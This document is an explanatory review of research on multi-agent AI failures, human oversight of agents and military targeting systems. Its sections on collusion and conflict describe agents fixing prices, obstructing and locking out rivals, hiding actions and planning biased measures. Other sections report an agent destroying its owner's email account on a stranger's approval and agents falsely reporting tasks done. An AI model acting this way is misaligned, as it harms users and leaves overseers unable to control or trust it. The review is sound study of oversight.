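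Those failure rates come from models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to current systems. The breakdown is more useful because it suggests that better system design could prevent many failures. In one system, changing the workflow raised the success rate by 9.4%. But *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that better evidence reduced failures, while changes to team structure mainly altered which failures occurred. Agents failed to correct earlier mistakes in every kind of task the paper covered.

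The 14 types also come from systems whose agents all share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of the failures it lists have no counterpart among the 14 types, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

### Models that are wrong together

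A second checker adds less when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency for 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random.

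The study covers more than 350 models, but the 60% figure applies only to those 71. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, well above the 13% that random choice would have produced.

Models from the same company or built on the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A company that replaces a weak checker with a strong one from another developer should therefore expect fewer errors overall, but the worker may also make a larger share of the errors that remain.

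Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader consistently overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever both had made the same mistake. They also simulated 20 employers who ranked the same applicants and each interviewed their top quarter. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated.

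In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote usually failed because the models that answered correctly were outnumbered. A reviewer without an answer key may not know which model is best, and a vote could still be more accurate than a model picked at random. But a reviewer who treated the majority answer as confirmed would have been wrong about one time in six.

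Similar models also tend to act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes 30 agents that started work on the same game at the same time. Eighteen of them each created a separate copy of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

In another of these experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Retrying a failed request is sensible for a single agent but clogs the system when every agent does it, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

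The figure comes from a single run. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. The company suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules. A limit on how often each agent may send a request would be simpler and would not depend on the agents' cooperation.

### What a coordinator can contain

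Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of agent arrangements in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, which gave 260 combinations after one model was withdrawn. All the arrangements had the same total token budget.

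| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average turns | Error factor in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers that debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator plus messages between peers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The error factor in the last column estimates, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination. A factor of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed on 63% of tasks and a lone agent on 53%, so their failure rate was about 1.2 times as high. The error factor also did not predict success once Kim, Gu and colleagues had accounted for their other measures, such as efficiency.

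The case for an orchestrator is clearer for particular kinds of error. Lone agents left out information they needed in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. The supplier-contract chain lost its inspection clause through this type of mistake, which an orchestrator can catch by comparing the sub-agents' work. Adding messages between peers raised coordination failures from 1.8% to 12.4%. The independent agents were a weak baseline in this comparison because the component that joined their outputs did not compare them or take a vote.

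Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, agents could study company filings, news and operations separately, and an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a lone agent. In one team, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked the inventory, although a lone agent could do both almost at once. Averaged over all the tasks and teams, the effect of using a team was close to zero.

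Teams were least useful on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This finding had the strongest statistical support, though the samples for two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks each. The fixed budget also put teams at a disadvantage, since each agent got a smaller share of it. Anthropic's 2025 research system is an example of what a team can do when its owner pays for more tokens.

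A central agent can also spread mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection. The error spreads at first if *βρ* > *δ*, where *β* is the chance that it passes from one agent to another that reads its output, *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round, and *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected. For example, if every agent exchanges messages with four others, *ρ* is 4, and an error with a 10% chance of passing along each connection spreads at first if agents have less than a 40% chance of dropping it each round.

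In the experiments, errors took over quickly in groups built around a hub and more slowly in decentralised ones. A hub can check every message that passes through it, but any error it misses reaches every agent. An orchestrator that only forwards messages spreads errors without checking for them. This could explain why the results seem to contradict those of Kim, Gu and colleagues.

Large groups can work well when their members don't depend on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. With the Claude Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two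 methods were about equally efficient. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so they complemented each other. Some agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

When agents had to build on one another's work, newer models did better. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a fantasy game. Groups of 80 agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but most were never merged, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high completion rate and real sharing of code. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

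### Knowing whom to believe

A group can have all the information it needs and still decide wrongly. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, which Anthropic adapted for groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents favour the wrong candidate. Each agent also knows facts that the rest don't, and these make the other candidate the better choice. The group will choose correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and the others give it enough weight.

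Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favored the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the errors came from the discussion. Human groups often fail in the same way.

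A four-to-none vote in such a discussion may mean that nobody pressed the decisive fact, but it looks like strong support to anyone who reads only the outcome. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in forecasting, where peer criticism led a group to abandon a correct minority view. In another case, the later stages of a chain produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

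Making agents more willing to believe each other would not solve this problem. Anthropic also tested a listener agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener received no warning that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a careful listener could notice the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy on the route decisions, while Sonnet models fell as low as 62%.

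An agent that trusts everyone will follow a liar, but if it always sides with the majority, it will ignore a colleague who has the decisive fact. Newer models did better on the test involving lies, and the strongest models did much better on the hidden-profile test, so neither weakness looks permanent. Human institutions deal with these problems partly by tracking reputations and letting people challenge evidence, and Anthropic notes that agents do not yet have equivalents.

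### Collusion and conflict

Agents that cooperate well may do so at others' expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents run competing shops that paid the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents began to coordinate almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

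When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Identical prices alone would not prove it, since strong competition can also push every seller to the same price, just above cost. A regulator would mainly need to know how far above cost the prices stay. But the experiment does show that blocking private messages is not enough to stop agents from coordinating, and an overseer who reads only messages may see nothing wrong.

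Anthropic also tested groups of agents with conflicting instructions. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite one program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, and started with no information about the others. Over four hours, agents with every model tested came to treat the others' interference as deliberate, obstructed one another, and concealed some of what they were doing. In some runs, one agent locked the others out.

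How these conflicts ended varied between models. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and counted a truce only if all three agents accepted a resolution. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. Greater ability did not always make agents more peaceful. In some episodes with Mythos models, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done.

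Agents can also reach a truce without human control over how they settle the conflict. In many of the successful runs, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to decide. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to find the best-performing version of the program, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. Nobody with authority over the project had agreed to settle it that way. In its written reasoning, one agent considered how to choose measures that would appear neutral but favour its own version.

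Anthropic could find that plan because the agent had written it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

The conflict came from the tasks people had set, not from the agents' own goals. Restricting the agents' access to one another's work, or telling each agent about the others, might have prevented much of it.

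### Teams that drop an ethical concern

Instructions can also conflict with the standards a model has learned to follow. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks. Ten were set in a simulated consultancy and based on real enforcement actions by US agencies. The other two involved writing software, such as a news recommender that should attract views without spreading misinformation. In every task, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics than the single agents.

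The largest differences were in the consultancy. A bank asked how to make more money from consumer loans. Its most profitable products charged higher rates to people with poor credit. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target those customers and proposed a financial-health programme instead. On scales from 0 to 1, its proposals scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that would refinance automatically. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

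The division of work partly explains this. An agent that calculates financial projections can do its job without considering who will take out the loans. In the software teams, no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. Some consultancy agents raised concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. A person who reads only the finished proposal would not know that any agent had objected.

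Shen and colleagues found that single agents still scored higher on ethics than teams when refusals to do the work were excluded, so refusals alone do not explain the gap. People who rated the proposals without knowing which system had produced each one also found the gap. The researchers deliberately used tasks that set profit against people's welfare, so the results do not show how often teams face such choices.

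The gap between single agents and teams also depended on the model. In the consultancy tasks, it was much smaller with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Models from other companies also showed a smaller gap, though their ethics scores were lower to begin with. Changing the organisation from a flat group to a hierarchy or a hub made little difference. A better model may therefore do more to close the gap than a different structure.

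### Agents with email accounts and real tools

Most of these experiments restricted what agents could do and who they could interact with. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines (*Agents of Chaos*). Four agents used the Kimi K2.5 model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others trying to make them misbehave.

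The result was eleven case studies of failure, including cases where agents disclosed private information, obeyed people who had no authority over them, or passed unsafe practices to other agents. In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually offered to reset its whole email account, and the researcher approved this twice. Ash then lost access to its mail, and it had not properly checked that the secret was gone.

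A human approved the reset beforehand, so in a sense Ash had a human in the loop. But that person was not Ash's owner, and the reset destroyed something that belonged to the owner. An approval step protects an owner only if the agent can tell whose approval counts. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not, which would have misled an owner who relied on those reports.

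Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often failures occur. One example can prove that a weakness exists, but not that it is common. They also gave the agents more freedom than usual and let strangers contact them, against the security advice for the software. Some of the attacks failed.

The agents also relied heavily on people, who started most of what they did. They rarely used the functions that let them act on a schedule, and usually asked for detailed instructions, even after an owner had told one of them to work autonomously. Getting one agent to check email and reply when appropriate took several days, because it kept answering messages it had already answered. At least in this study, poor judgement about authority was a bigger problem than any tendency to escape supervision.

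### Short runs, similar models and missing overseers

Two weeks is a long time for an experiment of this kind. Anthropic's game-building groups ran for 12 hours and its conflicts ran for four hours, while Barrak's chains had only three steps. A company's agents might share files for months. That would give mistakes more time to spread but also give people more chances to find them, and short experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

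Many of the groups were also copies of one model, which probably exaggerates how alike agents will be in real use. It is less clear that mixing models makes a group better. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Teams with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and teams in which peers debated did only 2 points better. These preliminary tests used one set of tasks and measured success on them. They did not measure whether mixed teams are better at noticing their own mistakes.

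The tasks are artificial in ways that bias the results in different directions. Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what makes real handoffs difficult, while the hidden profile and the incompatible instructions build in a problem that an ordinary project might never have. Models have also changed quickly. Barrak used GPT-4o, and Shen and colleagues mainly used Opus 4.1. Newer models in several of these experiments behaved so differently that the old failure rates are not reliable estimates for current systems.

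Hardly any of these experiments include an overseer, which is their most serious gap for the question of oversight. Shapira and colleagues let owners intervene but did not measure how well the owners understood what was happening. When Anthropic's agents called a truce and asked for a person to decide, the experiment ended without testing whether that person could have worked out which agent had done what. None of these studies had the same reviewers trace an error both through one agent's work and through the work of ten agents.

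## Studies of the people who oversee AI agents

The calculation of how many reviewers a group of agents needs assumes that each reviewer examines every action properly. Researchers have begun to test that assumption by interviewing and observing people who supervise agents. Most of their subjects use agents to write software, and most oversee one agent at a time.

### What developers check and what they skip

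Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve used agents daily at work, and thirteen had been programming for at least seven years.

The developers oversaw the agents in four ways. Before assigning a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent and broke it into pieces small enough to test, sometimes writing the hardest part of the code themselves. They could also watch the agent work, and they reviewed the result afterwards.

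The developers rarely watched their agents work, probably because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Those who did watch relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Intervening did not always help. One developer found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work. They found code harder to understand when they hadn't written it, and one spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Whenever an agent fixed a mistake, they felt they had to check everything again in case it had changed something else.

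The developers took shortcuts: they judged the work by the agent's plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest. They also tended to trust the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and some are reasonable. Tests are good evidence that code works if a person has checked that they cover what the software should do. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. The developers also took more care when more was at stake. One read every line of code that other teams relied on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

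Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews recorded what people said they did but didn't measure how many errors they missed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. An employer therefore can't tell whether oversight is working by asking reviewers whether they checked or how sure they are.

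### Approving without reading

Many agents keep a human in the loop by asking for permission before they act. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read these requests carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. This is approval fatigue, in which repeated requests lead people to pay less attention to each one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the software approved actions automatically. Some users choose that setting to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 105, the request contained too little information for the user. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The sample includes only cases that went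 wrong, so it doesn't show how risky automatic approval is overall.

Fatigue is only part of the problem, because even an attentive user may be unable to judge an approval request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

A long record of approvals is also weak evidence of how far people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit or a need to keep moving. Several participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. Agents also look for another way to reach the goal when a user refuses a request, so a user who objects to the goal itself has to say so as well as refusing the action.

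Automation bias can mislead people even when they aren't tired. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems or followed faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% even when the information needed to catch the mistake was available. The pilots were using older automation, so this figure is not an estimate of the error rate among people supervising AI agents.

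### Auditing, monitoring and steering

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, is based mainly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there were testing how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex performed routine scientific tasks.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes control. Adding a confirmation request is easier than giving users a clear account of what an agent has done.

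In one of their cases, the laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

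The lead researcher monitored the work with a simple graph of a fly's left and right leg positions. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong. But the graph could miss smaller mistakes. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moved data between them could shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looked plausible.

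Passi and Singh conclude that builders should show overseers the few signs that matter most, instead of everything the agent does. That seems sensible, but their evidence on live monitoring is limited because the team mostly examined outputs and logs after each run and did not watch the agents continuously.

Steering means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts, and the team disagreed about how much to specify. A short prompt left the agent to choose a method, which might be wrong, while a detailed one risked giving away the solution. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more because it used more tokens. Giving away the solution is only a problem in a test, but a user who has to spell out every step saves little by delegating.

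These cases come from one laboratory, where experts were looking for failures on tasks they understood well. Most overseers are less able to notice failures. The cases do not show how often such mistakes occur.

### When several agents do the work

Passi and Singh illustrate the burden of auditing with an example from another study. Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A person with a list of the birthplaces and a map could probably answer the question faster than they could read the log. But when people have no independent way to check an answer, the log may be the best evidence available.

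*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested people supervising a multi-agent system. Participants missed small but important errors in its long record, and could rely on the system too much when its overall process seemed reasonable. With a new interface the researchers designed, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they did not become meaningfully more accurate at judging whether the work was correct. Speed is useful when there is a lot to review, but the extra confidence might lead people to stop checking too soon.

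Using several agents can also falsely reassure people. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the results more if they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models often chose the same wrong answer in the tests of correlated errors.

The other findings about approval and review mostly concern a single agent. They probably also apply to groups of agents, since a larger group produces more to read and more requests to answer. But none of these studies measured how much worse the same people do as agents are added.

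### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that today's agents produce more than people can follow and keep asking for approval, so people fall back on quick judgements. They also argue that people lose the skills they need to spot mistakes as they do less of the underlying work. Mitchell and Ghosh had already argued in 2025 against developing fully autonomous agents.

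They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later users would then find problems even harder to notice.

This is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its most direct evidence about agents comes from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues and from developers' own accounts of how tedious it is to supervise agents. That evidence supports the claim that oversight is often shallow, but it doesn't show that anyone became a worse overseer over time. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into chatbots, medical AI and older automation to argue that overseers get worse, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Passi also co-wrote the developer study and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the agreement among the three works is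 not independent confirmation.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators lose their skills when automation takes over the routine work that kept them in practice. They still have to monitor the system and step in when it fails. A more reliable system gives them even less practice, and the failures that remain may be the hardest to handle. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned by running it themselves, while their successors would not have that experience.

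In the supplier-contract chain, an employee whose job used to be reading contracts might wonder why the payment schedule doesn't mention an inspection. Someone who has only ever approved payments has less reason to ask, even if they are alert and have plenty of time.

### The evidence from endoscopy

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination.

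The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because it was observational and the patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Doctors might have been busier or seen patients with fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which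 could strongly affect what they find. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, so part of the decline may be a return to normal after unusually good results. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they meant their work to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

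A later trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
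|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before.

The two results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have become less attentive whenever it was off. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this effect may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which a less attentive doctor might miss first. Its results for experienced doctors are too uncertain to rule out a fall from about 28% to 23%, which is close to the Polish result.

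Learning with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, but the study covered only six doctors.

All these studies are about AI tools that mark images, not agents, and they test for skill loss by measuring how well doctors work without the tools. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over from a failed system from detecting its errors. The endoscopy studies are relevant to taking over, but someone supervising agents usually has to detect errors, and a person could keep the skill to do a job unaided while still accepting an agent's mistakes. Bainbridge's argument remains plausible for agents, but none of these studies measured overseers' skills before and after months of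 supervising agents.

### What might restore attention

Many people would argue that better design and training can fix these problems. The simplest improvement is to ask users for approval less often. One way to do this is to let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where it can't damage anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports Anthropic's finding that this cut approval requests from its coding agent by 84%. With only about one in six requests left, users should find it easier to read each one carefully. But the figure doesn't measure how many errors users catch, and the protection depends on someone setting up the sandbox correctly.

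Another option is to make lasting permissions narrower. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a specific boundary, such as one folder, instead of to everything a tool could do. Participants used lasting permissions more often, but each one exposed less. This improves security without requiring people to pay more attention, which may be why it is more promising than telling them to read carefully.

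Designers can also make people think before they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking overseers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. In a 2021 study of ordinary decision-support software, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that steps like this made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than explanations alone did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them.

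Training has a more mixed record. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which doctors trained to understand AI were still misled by its wrong advice. The trial shows that training doesn't always prevent this, though it may still help. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, which addresses Bainbridge's concern more directly, but they don't measure how much practice doctors would need.

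Errors planted in an agent's output can measure how much reviewers miss, and Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error should also trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. This has a big advantage over asking reviewers how confident they are, but the paper reports no measured effect on how many real errors people catch. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, and employers might use the results to judge staff performance. In a chain of agents, the software also has to remove any planted error the reviewer misses before the next agent acts on it.

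## Military decision-support systems in use

Armed forces already run chained systems that end with a person approving an attack. A decision-support system is software that recommends options to a person who formally makes the decision. Those used for targeting usually combine image-recognition programs, databases, ranking algorithms and, more recently, language models. Most are chains rather than groups of agents. The officer who approves the attack is in much the same position as the employee who approves payments in the supplier-contract chain, but with far more at stake. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review of reported systems, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn that the word "support" implies that such software strengthens human judgement, when it may also weaken it.

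### From sensor to strike order

The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes its use. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box. In the same program, the user picks a target, compares the forces that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result.

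Several components do the work behind that screen, and information can drop out whenever one hands over to the next.

| Stage | What it passes on | What the next stage may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and records | Images, radar signals, intercepted messages, database entries | Places nobody watched and changes nobody recorded |
| Detection | A labelled box around an object | Objects the software missed, and other ways to read the image |
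| Data fusion | One entry on a map | How old each source is, and whether two sources share an origin |
| Ranking | An ordered list of targets | Why a site became a candidate at all |
| Choice of weapon | A few strike options | Options the software ruled out, and doubts about the target itself |

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and current models may do much better. A person who checks the software's labels can correct a wrong one, but has nothing to check when the software misses an object altogether.

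Data fusion merges information from different sources into a single picture, which can make one mistake look like several confirmations. Suppose an old record lists a building as a barracks, an analyst's report repeats the label from that record, and a drone films trucks outside. The map now shows a barracks with three supporting sources, but only the trucks are new evidence, and trucks visit many kinds of building. The ranking software may put the site high on the list because it is near a military base. The next component works out how best to hit the site, not whether it is a barracks.

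*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes what people at the end of a more advanced chain might see. In this scenario, analysts get a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. One analyst asks for ways to strike a target, then asks again when the target is about to move. The system suggests a weapon already within reach and notes that it has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target will escape.

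That is probably more information than many officers had in the past. But as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, the system has framed the choice before the officer sees it. The officer is comparing two ways of striking one target, and would have to set that comparison aside to ask whether the target was correctly identified in the first place. Software can make this easier by linking to the sources, but the officer still needs a reason to open them and enough time to read them.

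### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most widely quoted evidence for Maven comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting team that had more than 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) date this to 2022 in *Beyond Targeting*, while CSIS attributes it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. An early test in 2020 had not gone especially well.

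Much of the work Maven replaced was drudgery. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. But the comparison is between an exercise and a real war two decades apart, and sensors and communications improved a lot in that time, so Maven doesn't account for the whole difference. The figure also measures staffing and speed, not mistakes. A staff of 2,000 is slow and expensive, but more people have a chance to notice when something looks wrong.

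Palantir has since connected Anthropic's Claude to Maven, where it can answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, while people were becoming less able to cross-check the results (GZERO Media, 2026).

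The United States used Maven heavily in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month, roughly 430 a day.

A rate of 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long people spent on each target, because many people work at the same time and planners can prepare an opening attack well in advance. The number of reviewers in the Iran war is not public, but as an illustration, a team of 20 people each working a 12-hour shift would have about 14 minutes of one person's time for each of 1,000 targets, or less than three minutes for each of 5,000. That time would have to cover every step from assembling the evidence to choosing the weapon.

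### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Torpey (2026). Torpey's article, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. The officials blamed bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven.

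US databases had wrongly listed the compound as a Revolutionary Guard site for years before the war. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the neighbouring base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

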